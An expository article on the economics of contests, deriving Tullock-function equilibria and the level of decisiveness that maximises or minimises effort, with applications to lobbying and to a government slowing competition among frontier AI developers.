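# How Decisive Should a Contest Be? Contest Design and Its Use to Slow AI Competition

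## What decisiveness is and how effort depends on it

In economics, a contest is a competition in which every side spends something to improve its chance of winning a prize, and nobody gets the spending back. For example, two architects who want the same commission each pay for drawings, models and weeks of staff time. The client hires only one of them, and the other cannot recover what they spent. In *Contest Functions*, Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya list advertising, lobbying, lawsuits, patent races, election campaigns, sport and war among the situations economists have treated as contests.

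How hard the architects work depends partly on how the client chooses. If the client picks on a whim, better drawings barely improve an architect's chance of winning. If the client always takes the better design, even a small improvement can win the commission. Decisiveness is how strongly greater effort raises the chance of winning, and contest theory studies how contestants respond to it. Competing AI developers may hurry because whoever arrives first stands to take most of the market. A government might give them less reason to hurry by making a lead count for less. Whether this would work depends on how effort responds to decisiveness, and a more decisive contest doesn't always produce more effort.

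### The Tullock function

A contest success function is the rule that turns contestants' efforts into their chances of winning. The most common one comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it in 1980 to study rent seeking, the spending of resources to win a favour such as a licence or a subsidy. For two contestants with efforts x1 and x2, the first contestant's chance is

p1 = x1^r / (x1^r + x2^r)

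and if neither makes any effort, each has an even chance. The exponent r is decisiveness; other authors call it discriminatory power or the accuracy level. Dividing p1 by p2 shows what it does, because the odds come out as (x1/x2)^r. For a contestant who spends twice as much as the rival, that gives:

| Decisiveness r | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
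| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% |

At r = 0 effort makes no difference and the contest is a pure lottery. At r = 1 it works like a raffle, and a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. As r grows without limit the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest effort is certain to win and no one gets their effort back. Jia and colleagues describe r as a measure of noise. Suppose the prize goes to the best performance, and performance is effort multiplied by luck. Luck then outweighs effort when r is low and hardly matters when r is high.

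In this formula, the chances of winning depend only on the ratio of efforts. If both architects double their spending, their chances stay the same but both have less money, which is the basic reason contests can waste so much.

The exponent also changes how much a small effort is worth. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, showed that when r is above 1, returns to effort increase at first. At r = 3, against a rival who spends 100, each extra unit adds more to the chance of winning than the unit before it, until the contestant has spent about 79. A small effort is then nearly useless, so the choice is between competing seriously and staying out.

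### How much effort the contestants choose

Suppose contestant i values the prize at V_i and each unit of effort costs 1, so that its expected payoff is p_i·V_i − x_i. Set the stronger contestant's valuation at V1 = 1 and the weaker one's at V2 = ω, where the strength ratio ω is between 0 and 1. A lower ω means a more unequal contest. "Stronger" here means that the contestant values the prize more, but the same algebra covers differences in the cost of effort. A contestant whose effort costs twice as much competes as though it valued the prize half as much.

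Each side raises its effort until one more unit adds only as much expected prize as it costs. For the stronger contestant the condition is

r·V1·x1^(r−1)·x2^r / (x1^r + x2^r)^2 = 1

Multiplying both sides by x1 gives

x1 = r·V1·x1^r·x2^r / (x1^r + x2^r)^2

The weaker contestant's condition leads to the same expression with V2 in place of V1. The two efforts therefore stand in the same proportion as the two valuations, x2 = ω·x1. Putting that back into the right-hand side makes x1 cancel there, and what remains is the equilibrium effort, the level at which neither side gains by changing its own effort alone:

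x_i = r·V_i·ω^r / (1 + ω^r)^2

The two efforts sum to a total effort of r·ω^r·(1 + ω) / (1 + ω^r)^2. *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players* (Sahm, 2022) uses this expression to compare levels of decisiveness. The stronger contestant's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + ω^r).

When the weaker contestant values the prize half as much as the stronger one (ω = 0.5) and r = 1, the stronger contestant exerts effort of 0.222 and the weaker 0.111, for a total of 0.333. The stronger contestant wins two-thirds of the time. Cutting r to 0.5 lowers total effort to 0.182 and the stronger contestant's chance of winning to 59%.

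In the effort formula, r appears both as a multiplier and inside ω^r. Raising r increases both contestants' effort through the multiplier but reduces it through ω^r, because a more decisive contest gives the weaker side less hope of winning, and when the weaker side is discouraged, the stronger side can ease off too. The most decisive contest therefore generally doesn't produce the most effort.

The effect of a higher valuation also depends on whose valuation rises. Nti (2001), in *Rent-seeking with asymmetric valuations*, found that when the weaker side values the prize more, both sides raise their efforts, but when the stronger side values it more, it raises its own effort and the weaker side reduces its effort. With r = 1 and the same starting point as before, raising the weaker side's valuation from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the stronger side's effort to 0.247 and the weaker side's to 0.198.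 Doubling the stronger side's valuation instead raises its effort to 0.32 and cuts the weaker side's from 0.111 to 0.08.

With n equal contestants who each value the prize at V, the same steps give each an effort of r·V·(n−1)/n², and a total of

r·V·(n−1)/n

At r = 1, two contestants each spend a quarter of the prize, for a total of half the prize. Three contestants each spend two-ninths, for a total of two-thirds. As the number of contestants increases, each spends less, but total spending rises.

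Those totals are examples of rent dissipation, the share of the prize's value that contestants use up in competing for it. The economist Alex Dickson and his co-authors treat it as a guide to how much society might lose from a contest. It is only a guide because the effort may leave something useful behind. A losing laboratory's research, for example, may benefit many more people than a losing lobbyist's dinners do. Another measure is selection, how reliably the contest gives the prize to the strongest contestant. It applies only when contestants differ in strength. In the example with ω = 0.5 and r = 1, the stronger contestant wins two times in three.

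### Three ranges of decisiveness

The effort formula does not hold for every r. Sahm sets out three ranges of r for two unequal contestants, relying on Ewerhart's (2017) proof in *Revenue ranking of optimally biased contests* that the contest has only one equilibrium for any r up to 2.

The formula holds as long as r is no higher than the threshold that solves r = 1 + ω^r. In this range each contestant settles on a single level of effort, which game theorists call a pure strategy. Solved numerically, the threshold is about 1.38 when ω = 0.5 and about 1.83 when ω = 0.9. It is exactly 2 when the contestants are equal. At the threshold, the weaker contestant's expected payoff falls to zero. Above it, the weaker contestant would rather stay out, because the effort given by the formula would exceed the value of its chance of winning. But if it were certain to stay out, the stronger contestant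 could win with almost no effort, and entering would then be worthwhile for the weaker one.

Between that threshold and r = 2, the equilibrium is semi-mixed. The stronger contestant always exerts the same effort, while the weaker one chooses at random whether to compete.

When r is above 2, both contestants randomise their effort, and their average effort and chances of winning are the same as in an all-pay auction, whatever the value of r. In that auction, the weaker side never puts in more effort than ω, because the prize is worth only ω to it. The stronger side picks an effort at random between 0 and ω. The weaker side makes no effort with probability 1 − ω and otherwise picks at random from the same range. Expected total effort is (1 + ω)·ω/2. With ω = 0.5, this is 0.375, and the stronger side wins three times in four. The earlier formula would give 0.444 at r = 3, which is too high.

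When contestants randomise, dissipation in a particular contest can differ from average dissipation. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* distinguishes the two. Two equal contestants in an all-pay auction together spend the full value of the prize on average, but in about half of such contests they spend more than the prize is worth.

These results are for two contestants. With n equal contestants, the formula for total effort holds only up to r = n/(n−1), which is 1.5 for three contestants, because beyond that point each would lose money by exerting the effort it gives. According to *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024), economists know very little about whether an equilibrium exists with several unequal contestants and r above 1. Real industries often have several unequal firms, so the two-contestant results are best read as showing only the direction of an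 effect.

### When only the gap counts

The Tullock function is a ratio form: spending 2 against 1 gives the same odds as spending 200 against 100. Hirshleifer argued that this is often unrealistic, and set beside it a difference form, in which only the gap between the contestants matters:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k·(x2 − x1)))

Here k plays the same role as r in the ratio form. With k = 0.04, spending 2 against 1 gives odds of 1.04 to 1, and spending 200 against 100 gives odds of about 55 to 1. An extra unit of effort adds most to a contestant's chance of winning when the contestants are level, whereas in the ratio form with r above 1 it adds most while the contestant is still behind.

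The two forms also differ in whether both sides can settle on making no effort. In the ratio form they cannot, at any r above zero, because if both did nothing, the smallest effort by one would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 100%. In the difference form, a tiny effort brings only a tiny gain. In Hirshleifer's example, k = 0.04 and the prize is worth 100 to each side. Neither side gains by spending anything, and each has an expected payoff of 50. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and still 100 to the other, the first side spends about 66, while the other spends nothing and keeps a 6.7% chance of winning. In the ratio form at r = 1, they would spend 64 and 16. The choice of form matters to anyone using a model to find ways to calm a race, because the ratio form rules out a complete truce by assumption.

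Still, the two forms are closely related. Replacing each effort in the difference form with its logarithm gives the ratio form, with k in place of r.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses the difference form to model competition between leading AI developers. Gan compares each developer's arrival date, the month when its AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A developer's odds of winning the commercial prize against a rival are exp(κ × its lead in months), where κ is the contest sensitivity. For a given κ, the odds depend only on the lead, so they don't change if every developer arrives a month later. At κ = 0 every developer has the same chance of winning, whatever its arrival date, and at a very large κ the first to arrive is almost certain to win.

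Gan sets κ at 0.075 per month, so a one-month lead multiplies the odds by about 1.08 and a one-year lead by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one third when all three are level. Nobody has measured κ in the AI industry. Gan chose this value because it leads the three developers in the model to put half their compute into research, which produces the speed Gan assumes for a race. κ cannot be compared directly with r, because κ measures the effect of a month's lead and r measures the effect of a proportional difference in effort.

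### Who sets the rule

Some contest organisers can deliberately change how decisive their contest is. Sahm gives the example of the International Table Tennis Federation, which replaced the 38 mm ball with a 40 mm one in October 2000 to slow the game and so reduce the role of chance. Legislators can do something similar by changing the size of a jury. In 2012, France cut the number of jurors in first-instance trials from nine to six.

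Many contests have no organiser, and their decisiveness follows from how the activity works. Jia and colleagues describe a result by the economists Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe about firms that compete for a patent. Each firm pays for experiments, each experiment yields an idea of random quality, and the patent goes to the best idea. If one firm runs 20 experiments and its rival runs 10, each of the 30 ideas is equally likely to be the best, so the larger programme wins with probability two thirds. This is a Tullock contest with r = 1, because each experiment is an independent draw.

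A government that wants to slow competing AI developers cannot set r or κ by law, because no official awards the commercial prize. But it can change the conditions that make a lead valuable, such as how soon rivals learn what the leader has found, or how easily customers can switch to a better product that arrives later.

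## Setting decisiveness to draw out the most effort

The sponsor of a research prize usually wants contestants to try as hard as possible. A government that wants to slow a race has the opposite aim, but it also needs to know which level of decisiveness produces the most effort. When contestants are unequal, that level is moderate, so making a very decisive contest slightly less decisive can increase effort.

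### Equal contestants

Two equal contestants who each value the prize at 1 put in a total effort of r/2, for any decisiveness r up to 2. A higher r doesn't discourage either of them, because both raise their effort equally and each still wins half the time. At r = 2, total effort reaches 1, and each contestant puts in 0.5 for an even chance at the prize, so on average neither gains anything from competing.

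The expected total effort stays at 1 when r rises above 2, so a designer who faces equal contestants can choose any r of 2 or more, though the contestants' efforts are predictable at exactly 2.

### Why effort peaks when contestants are unequal

When one contestant is stronger, the equilibrium effort can take a form that makes the peak easier to understand. If p1 and p2 are the two chances of winning in equilibrium, contestant i's effort is

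x_i = r·V_i·p1·p2

and total effort is r·(1 + ω)·p1·p2. The product p1·p2 measures how close the contest is. It equals 0.25 when both sides have an even chance, and it shrinks towards zero as the result becomes more predictable. A higher r multiplies effort directly but reduces this product.

Suppose the weaker contestant values the prize at a fifth of what the stronger one does (ω = 0.2). Doubling r from 0.5 to 1 cuts the weaker side's chance of winning from 31% to 17%, and p1·p2 falls by 35%. The doubling of r outweighs that fall, so total effort rises from 0.128 to 0.167. If r rises a further 15%, to 1.15, p1·p2 falls by a little over 15%, and total effort falls to 0.162.

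Epstein, Mealem and Nitzan, in *Lotteries vs. All-Pay Auctions in Fair and Biased Contests*, show that both sides exert less effort in an all-pay auction than at the best r. With ω = 0.5, their formulas give efforts of 0.277 for the stronger side and 0.139 for the weaker side at the best r, and average efforts of 0.25 and 0.125 in the auction. Although the stronger side exerts less effort in the auction, it wins more often, 75% of the time instead of 72%.

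At low r, lobbyists spend more as officials become more responsive to lobbying, but this fails at high r when the lobbyists are unequal. That contradicts a natural intuition, which Epstein and colleagues take from the economists Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale, that greater responsiveness should raise spending. Hanming Fang showed in 2002 that even a raffle, with r = 1, draws out more effort than an all-pay auction whenever the weaker side values the prize at less than about 41% of what the stronger side does.

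Strong contestants may relax less than the theory predicts. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) discusses stronger contestants who did not show the predicted drop in effort, and suggests they may not have expected their weaker rivals to give up. If stronger contestants keep trying, total effort falls less at high r than the formulas imply.

### How economists located the peak

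Economists proved the result in pieces because contestants behave differently in different ranges of r. Nti (2004), in *Maximum efforts in contests with asymmetric valuations*, found the best r within the lowest range, where each contestant settles on a single level of effort. Alcalde and Dahm (2010), in *Rent seeking and rent dissipation*, showed that when r is 2 or more, an equilibrium exists with the same payoffs as an all-pay auction. Epstein and colleagues proved that the best r in the lowest range always draws out more effort than the all-pay auction does, however small the gap between the contestants.

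Wang (2010), in *The Optimal Accuracy Level in Asymmetric Contests*, constructed an equilibrium for the range in between, where the weaker contestant sometimes stays out. In this equilibrium, total effort falls as r rises. Wang also found that the r that draws out the most effort is lower when the contestants are more unequal.

These results did not rule out other equilibria with different levels of effort. Ewerhart ruled these out for r up to 2 in 2017, and proved in *On the uniqueness of the mixed equilibrium in the Tullock contest* (2024) that the two-contestant game has exactly one equilibrium in randomised strategies. In 2022, Sahm combined the existing results to show that total effort changes smoothly with r, falls throughout the middle range and is flat from r = 2 onwards, so the peak must lie in the range that Nti had studied.

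### Calculating the best level

Sahm's rule is to calculate two values of r and use the smaller one. The first, r_A, is the point at which the formula for total effort stops rising. It solves

1 + ω^r + (1 − ω^r)·ln(ω^r) = 0

The second is the threshold r = 1 + ω^r, above which the weaker contestant sometimes stays out.

When ω is above about 0.28, the threshold is smaller than r_A, so the designer should raise r until the weaker contestant is barely willing to compete. When ω is below about 0.28, r_A is smaller, so the designer should stop at r_A, where the weaker contestant still expects a small gain. Sahm puts the switch at ω = 0.2804 and r = 1.2137. Nti had earlier approximated it at an ω of about 0.285.

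There is a shortcut for r_A, which Sahm does not give but which follows from his equation. Because r and ω enter the equation only through ω^r, it always has the same solution, ω^r = 0.2137. Taking logarithms gives

r_A = 1.543 / ln(1/ω)

For example, when ω = 0.2, ln(1/ω) is 1.609, so r_A is 0.96. The shortcut also shows that when r_A is the best choice, the weaker contestant wins about 18% of the time, whatever the value of ω.

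The figures in this table are calculations from the formulas, not numbers from Sahm's paper.

| Strength ratio ω | r_A | Threshold | Best r | Total effort at best r | Total effort at r = 1 | Total effort in an all-pay auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.416 | 0.333 | 0.375 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.12 |

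Inequality between the contestants reduces effort far more than a slightly wrong choice of r. With ω = 0.2, no value of r brings total effort above 0.167, and r = 1 produces almost as much effort as the best r. But larger mistakes matter. If a designer sets r at 0.96 because they believe ω is 0.2, and ω is really 0.5, total effort is 0.323 instead of 0.416.

Some designers care only about the winner's effort. A company that runs a competition for a technical solution, for example, may use only the winning entry. Sahm shows that the best r for the winner's effort is never lower than the best r for total effort. With ω = 0.2, it is about 1.07, compared with 0.96 for total effort. When ω is above 0.28, the same r is best for both goals, because the threshold limits r in both cases.

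### Handicapping the favourite

Sahm's designer has to apply the same rule to both contestants, but many real designers can favour one. Fu and Wu (2018), in *On the Optimal Design of Lottery Contests*, cite governments that prefer small firms in public procurement and colleges that award bonus points to minority applicants.

In the Tullock function, the designer can do this by multiplying the weaker contestant's effort by a fixed weight. Epstein and colleagues show that a weight of 1/ω produces the most effort. With ω = 0.5, each unit of the weaker contestant's effort counts double. Since the weaker contestant also exerts half as much effort as the stronger one, the weighted efforts are equal and each contestant wins half the time.

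The handicap removes the reason for limiting decisiveness. The product p1·p2 now stays at 0.25 however high r goes, so total effort is

r·(1 + ω)/4

and it keeps rising up to r = 2, where it reaches (1 + ω)/2, the average of the two valuations. With ω = 0.5 that is 0.75, compared with 0.416 for the best contest without a handicap. With ω = 0.2 it is 0.6, compared with 0.167. A handicapped all-pay auction yields the same average effort, so a designer gains nothing by going beyond r = 2. Ewerhart proved the general ranking: a designer who wants the most effort and can favour either side always prefers a higher r.

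A handicap is a form of levelling, or making contestants more equal in strength. Levelling and lower decisiveness can both give the weaker side a better chance, but they may move effort in opposite directions. With ω = 0.5 and r = 1, counting the weaker side's effort double raises its chance of winning from 33% to 50% and total effort from 0.333 to 0.375. Cutting r to 0.5 instead raises its chance to 41% but lowers total effort to 0.182. A policy that helps weaker competitors may therefore intensify a race if it works by levelling, or calm it if it works by lowering decisiveness.

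A designer who can withhold the prize can draw out still more effort. If the designer demands a minimum effort just below 1, the stronger contestant will meet it and the weaker one will stay out, so total effort is close to 1. Nti found that without limits on the rule, the best design works like an all-pay auction with such a minimum. Epstein and colleagues exclude this design because they require the contest to leave both sides a real chance. With ω = 0.5, that requirement lowers total effort by 0.25. The minimum also works only if someone can withhold the prize, and nobody can withhold the profits from a market.

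Even a designer who must treat both sides alike and always award the prize can draw out more effort than the Tullock function allows. *Optimal fair contests*, an online note on contest design, calculates that the most effort any such rule can produce is ω when ω is above 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise. When the contestants are more equal, with ω above 0.5, an all-pay auction with a cap of ω/2 achieves this maximum. Anyone who exceeds the cap loses to a rival who stays within it, so both sides spend ω/2 and each wins half the time. With ω = 0.8, total effort is 0.8, while the best Tullock contest yields about 0.73.

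The difference is much larger for very unequal contestants. With ω = 0.2, the maximum effort is 0.5, three times what the best Tullock contest draws out. In the note, a difference-form contest reaches this maximum, with the stronger side putting in 0.5 and the weaker side nothing. Sahm's rule gives the best r for a Tullock contest, but a designer who can use another kind of contest may do better.

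### Choosing the prizes as well

A designer may also be able to choose the number of prizes and the size of each. *Optimal contest design* (Letina, Liu and Netzer, 2023) lets the designer choose the prizes and the rule together, aiming to maximize total effort minus prize money. In the basic model, the contestants are equally able, and each extra unit of effort costs them more than the one before.

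The best design gives the same prize to everyone except one contestant, who gets nothing. The contest should be only moderately decisive. If it is too decisive, contestants randomise their effort, working hard in some contests and barely at all in others. When each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, uneven effort is harder overall than steady effort with the same average, so contestants do less for the same prize money.

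Letina and colleagues show that a nested Tullock contest can reach the optimum. The designer awards the first prize with the Tullock function, removes the winner, and repeats this for each remaining prize. The best r is the highest at which all contestants still settle on a single level of effort. It rises with the number of contestants and has no upper limit.

When there is a single prize and each unit of effort costs the same, adding contestants lowers the r that a designer needs. The total effort of equal contestants costs as much as the prize is worth at r = n/(n−1), which falls from 2 for two contestants to 1.33 for four. Adding contestants instead raises the r needed when all but one of them win something. The number of firms that can profit from a new technology may therefore matter as much as the number that compete to develop it.

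The analysis also explains why earlier studies of prizes seemed to conflict. Economists had found that effort increases in all-pay auctions when prizes are more equal, but in Tullock contests when most of the money goes to first place. An all-pay auction is too competitive to produce the most effort, so more equal prizes help by making it less competitive. A Tullock contest with a low r isn't competitive enough, so a large first prize helps by giving contestants more reason to try.

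Some of these conclusions depend on the contestants. If entering is costly, even the last-placed contestant may need a prize, or too few will take part. If contestants enjoy risk, a single large prize works best, but the contest should still be only moderately decisive. When more than two contestants differ in ability, Letina and colleagues have results only for small differences.

### More than two unequal contestants

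Sahm's rule has no simple equivalent for three or more unequal contestants. Ewerhart (2026) proved in *Solving the n-player Tullock contest* that no general formula built from ordinary arithmetic and roots can give their efforts or chances of winning. Anyone who wants the best r for a particular group has to find it numerically.

At r = 1 the efforts can still be calculated directly. *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* (Franke, Kanzow and colleagues, 2009) gives an example with a prize worth 1 and four contestants whose costs per unit of effort are 2, 3, 3.5 and 4. All four compete, but the last contestant drops out if its cost rises from 4 to 4.5. With only two contestants, the weaker one always makes some effort at r = 1.

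A designer who sets handicaps must also decide whom to keep in the contest. Franke and colleagues found that the best handicaps favour weak contestants but may leave the weakest with no reason to compete, because an advantage large enough to keep them involved would discourage stronger contestants. If more than two contestants are available, at least three should remain active. Handicaps are harder to set with three or more contestants than with two, where helping one simply hinders the other. Helping a third contestant also changes how hard the first two compete with each other.

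The link between handicaps and decisiveness seems to hold for larger groups. According to Fu and Wu, earlier work showed that a lottery contest (r = 1) can draw out more effort than an all-pay auction when the contestants are unequal and the designer treats them alike. When the designer can set the best handicaps for each type of contest, the auction always draws out more. Franke, Leininger and colleagues (2012) explain that the handicapped auction creates intense competition among a few contestants, while the handicapped lottery attracts more contestants.

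### What the results assume

The two-contestant results assume that everyone, including the designer, knows how much each side values the prize. *Selective Disclosure and Scoring Bias in Contests* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2023) relaxes part of this assumption. In its model, the prize is worth the same to both contestants, but nobody knows its value at first, and the designer chooses who receives information about it. Expected total effort is still highest when the designer offsets the difference between the contestants and gives both the same information.

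Other results change when only the contestants know their own abilities. If abilities are known and equal, adding contestants increases total effort. *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) finds that when abilities vary and are private, admitting more contestants reduces total effort if the number of equal prizes stays fixed. It also finds that individual effort is highest when two people compete for a single prize. A designer who knows little about the contestants may therefore do better by limiting entry than by adjusting r.

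The results also assume that each unit of effort costs the same. If cost is instead the square of effort, so that doubling effort quadruples cost, a contest with r = 2 produces the same spending as a contest with constant unit costs and r = 1. Before applying Sahm's rule, a designer has to know whether r describes the effect of extra money or of extra work. If doubling a research budget produces less than twice as much progress, the contest is less decisive in money than in progress.

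Finally, the one-round formulas assume that contestants choose their efforts once, at the same time, but in many races they can watch one another and respond. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) examines equal contestants at r = 1 who choose in turn. Three contestants who each see the earlier efforts put in a total of 0.789, compared with 0.667 for three who choose simultaneously and 0.75 for four who do. For a given number of contestants, total effort is lowest when all choose simultaneously and highest when each chooses separately after seeing all earlier efforts. The one-round formulas may therefore understate effort in a race whose contestants can see one another's progress.

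## Setting decisiveness to keep wasted effort low

When firms lobby for an import licence, the government will issue it to one of them however much they spend, so the lobbying only affects who gets it. Anyone who cares about the whole economy therefore wants total effort to be low, whereas the sponsor of a research prize wants it to be high. But the earlier advice for raising effort can't simply be reversed, because effort doesn't fall steadily as decisiveness falls.

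### Why economists count the effort as a loss

Tullock raised the problem in a 1967 paper on tariffs, monopolies and theft. Economists at the time measured the harm of a monopoly by the sales lost at the higher price. They left out the extra money that customers paid on the remaining sales, because it only moved from customers to the monopolist. Tullock objected that people spend resources to obtain such transfers. Theft also only moves money from one person to another, but thieves put time and tools into stealing, and owners spend money on locks.

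The omitted cost can be large. In a textbook monopoly with straight-line demand and constant costs, the transfer is twice as large as the loss from missing sales. If firms spent the whole transfer competing to become the monopolist, the total loss would be three times the conventional estimate.

Mealem and Nitzan's *Contest effort* separates lobbying, which uses up resources, from bribes, which only move money to an official. Bribery still causes some waste indirectly, because people will compete for official posts that attract bribes. An official who gains from the contestants' effort will prefer the r that produces the most effort, which is the worst r for everyone else if that effort is unproductive.

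### The pure lottery and what it gives up

When r = 0, effort cannot change anyone's odds, so nobody exerts any. Sahm treats setting r = 0 as the obvious way to minimise effort, and with the Tullock function it is the only way to reduce effort to zero.

A lottery gives the prize to the stronger contestant only half the time, and it loses whatever benefits the effort would have produced. Suppose each unit of effort uses resources worth 1 and produces benefits worth b to other people, so the net loss per unit is 1 − b. If b is 0.6, each unit still wastes 0.4, and r = 0 remains the best choice. If b is 1.5, each unit is a net gain, and the organiser should choose the r that produces the most effort. A moderate reduction in effort is the right aim only if the benefit of extra effort shrinks as effort grows, or if the organiser also cares who wins.

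In the difference form, an organiser can reduce effort to zero without using a pure lottery, as long as k times the larger valuation is at most 4. The winner is still random, because two contestants who make no effort have equal chances.

### Whether an organiser can keep its promise

Committing to a lottery is hard for an organiser because the contestants have already spent their money by the time the organiser picks a winner, and ignoring that spending doesn't recover it.

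Che and Gale (1998), in *Caps on Political Lobbying*, explain why even a benevolent politician would favour the bigger spender. She wants to give the prize to the lobbyist who will add more to social welfare, but she may not know how much each one values it. If she can see what they spent, she can make a better guess, because lobbyists who value the prize more spend more on average. With ω = 0.5, the bigger spender in an all-pay auction is the stronger contestant three times out of four.

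Lobbyists who expect her to reason this way will ignore the promised lottery and compete as they would in an all-pay auction. Total effort will then be 0.375 instead of zero. Che and Gale note that American legislation required lobbyists to disclose what they spent on each issue. Such a rule gives politicians the information they need to reward spending, though it may have other merits.

Corchon and Dahm (2011), in *Welfare maximizing contest success functions when the planner cannot commit*, study an organiser who chooses the winner after the contestants have made their efforts. They derive different contest success functions from the organiser's aims and attitudes, which closely resemble those economists commonly use. In their setting, an organiser cannot simply announce a low r, because the rule follows from what the organiser wants once the efforts are in. Lowering r would require changing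 who decides or what they know, for example by having an outside body run a public draw.

A commercial market is an even harder case, because customers choose after the firms have done their research and cannot promise in advance to ignore which product is better.

### When a small cut raises effort

An organiser that cannot reduce r to 0 may settle for a smaller reduction. But when the contestants are unequal, effort peaks at a moderate r, so the organiser needs to know how far r must fall before effort drops below its starting level.

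Sahm gives the condition under which total effort equals the all-pay level:

(1 + ω^r)² = 2r·ω^(r−1)

He does not solve it for particular contestants, so the solutions here and the figures in the table below are calculated from the published model. With ω = 0.5 and r = 1.175, ω^r is 0.443, so the left side is 1.443² and the right side is 2 × 1.175 × 0.886, both of which equal 2.08. Making an all-pay contest less decisive therefore lowers effort only if r falls below about 1.18. With ω = 0.2, r has to fall below about 0.46.

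For values of r between the threshold and 2, where the weaker contestant sometimes stays out, total effort is ω(1 + ω)·(r − 1)^((r−1)/r) / r. Together with the earlier formulas, this gives:

| Decisiveness r | Total effort, ω = 0.5 | Total effort, ω = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 0.375 | 0.120 |
| 1.75 | 0.379 | 0.121 |
| 1.5 | 0.397 | 0.127 |
| 1.38 | 0.416 | 0.133 |
| 1.25 | 0.391 | 0.146 |
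| 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 |
| 0.75 | 0.263 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.182 | 0.128 |
| 0.25 | 0.093 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

As r falls from 2, effort rises at first because the weaker contestant competes more often. With ω = 0.5, it competes half the time at r = 2, 79% of the time at r = 1.5, and always at r = 1.38. The stronger contestant responds by raising its own effort from 0.25 to 0.265 and then to 0.277.

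The effect of cutting r therefore depends on its starting value. With ω = 0.5, any cut from 1.3 lowers effort. A cut from 1.5 lowers effort only if it brings r below about 1.28, and a cut from 5 to 2.5 leaves effort unchanged. Effort falls to half its all-pay level when r is about 0.52, so a government that wants a large reduction has to make effort matter much less than it does in an ordinary raffle (r = 1).

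The rise in effort is proportionally largest when the contestants are very unequal. From the all-pay level to the peak, effort grows by 39% with ω = 0.2, by 11% with ω = 0.5 and by only about 2% with ω = 0.8. But very unequal contestants waste little effort. Nearly equal contestants waste far more, 0.72 in an all-pay contest with ω = 0.8, and their effort drops below the all-pay level once r falls below about 1.66. Equal contestants reduce their effort as soon as r falls below 2. Lowering decisiveness is therefore least likely to backfire in close races, which waste the most effort.

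Laboratory evidence suggests that making a contest between equals less decisive reduces waste, but by less than theory predicts. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) discusses an experiment in which Millner and Pratt had pairs of people compete for a prize worth $8. At r = 1 the average participant spent $2.24, slightly more than the predicted $2, and each pair used up 56% of the prize. At r = 3 the average was $3.34, and each pair used up 84%. Lowering r from 3 to 1 therefore cut waste by a third, whereas theory predicts that it should halve. The experiment did not test unequal contestants, so it can't show whether small cuts in decisiveness backfire.

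### Comparing a raffle with an all-pay auction

Many proposals in effect replace a contest that the highest effort always wins with one that leaves something to chance. *Lottery versus All-Pay Auction Models of Lobbying* (Fang, 2002) compares the two for lobbyists who value the prize differently. Its lottery is the raffle with r = 1, not a pure lottery.

With two lobbyists, total effort is ω/(1 + ω) in the raffle and ω(1 + ω)/2 in the all-pay auction. Dividing the first by the second gives

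2 / (1 + ω)²

The raffle wastes more when this ratio is above 1, which happens when ω is below Fang's limit of √2 − 1, or about 41%. If a licence is worth $100 million to one firm and $50 million to another, the raffle lowers spending from $37.5 million to $33.3 million. If the licence is worth only $20 million to the second firm, the raffle raises spending from $12 million to $16.7 million.

Mealem and Nitzan explain that the gap between the lobbyists affects spending less in a raffle than in an auction. Epstein and colleagues proved that for every unequal pair of lobbyists, some r below 2 produces more waste than the auction. Adding chance to a contest therefore reduces waste only if the amount of chance suits the contestants.

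Still, the raffle has an advantage when combined with a spending limit. Che and Gale found that a limit can increase total effort in an all-pay auction with two bidders. Take ω = 0.5 and a limit of 0.24. Neither side can outbid a rival who spends the full 0.24, so both spend that much and each wins half the time. Total effort rises from 0.375 to 0.48. A limit reduces total effort only if it is below about 0.19. Fang showed that a limit never increases total effort in the raffle. With ω = 0.5 and a limit of 0.15, for example, the weaker side raises its effort from 0.111 to 0.124, but the stronger side has to cut its own from 0.222 to 0.15, so the total falls.

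### How much of the prize contestants can lose

Rent dissipation can take almost any value. Häfner and Nöldeke (2016), in *Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests*, study two contestants who value the prize equally but whose efforts may count unequally. Contestant i's effort carries a weight α_i, with the two weights adding up to 1, so the first contestant's chance of winning is

p1 = α1·x1^r / (α1·x1^r + α2·x2^r)

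Both contestants then choose the same effort, and each wins with a probability equal to its weight. The share of the prize that they use up is

d = 2·α1·α2·r

as long as r is no higher than 1 divided by the larger weight. Häfner and Nöldeke prove that the right weights and r can produce any lost share above zero, up to the whole prize, with any division of the rest between the contestants.

An organiser can also choose the outcome first and then calculate the weights and r that produce it. Suppose the organiser wants the contestants to lose only 10% of the prize between them, with expected gains of 60% for one and 30% for the other. The weights are then 0.65 and 0.35, and r is 0.22. If each contestant should instead expect to gain 45%, the weights are equal and r is 0.2.

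An organiser can therefore reduce waste by favouring one side, without changing r. At r = 1, contestants waste effort worth half the prize under equal weights, but only 18% of it under weights of 0.9 and 0.1. This is the reverse of levelling, and its drawback is that one contestant wins 90% of the time even though both try equally hard.

Using taxes to level a contest can also increase wasted effort. In an all-pay auction with ω = 0.5, suppose the government reduces the stronger side's prize by 0.25 and adds 0.25 to the weaker side's. Both sides then compete for a prize of 0.75, and total effort doubles from 0.375 to 0.75. Mealem and Nitzan report that this kind of equalising tax produces the most effort of any scheme that pays for itself on average.

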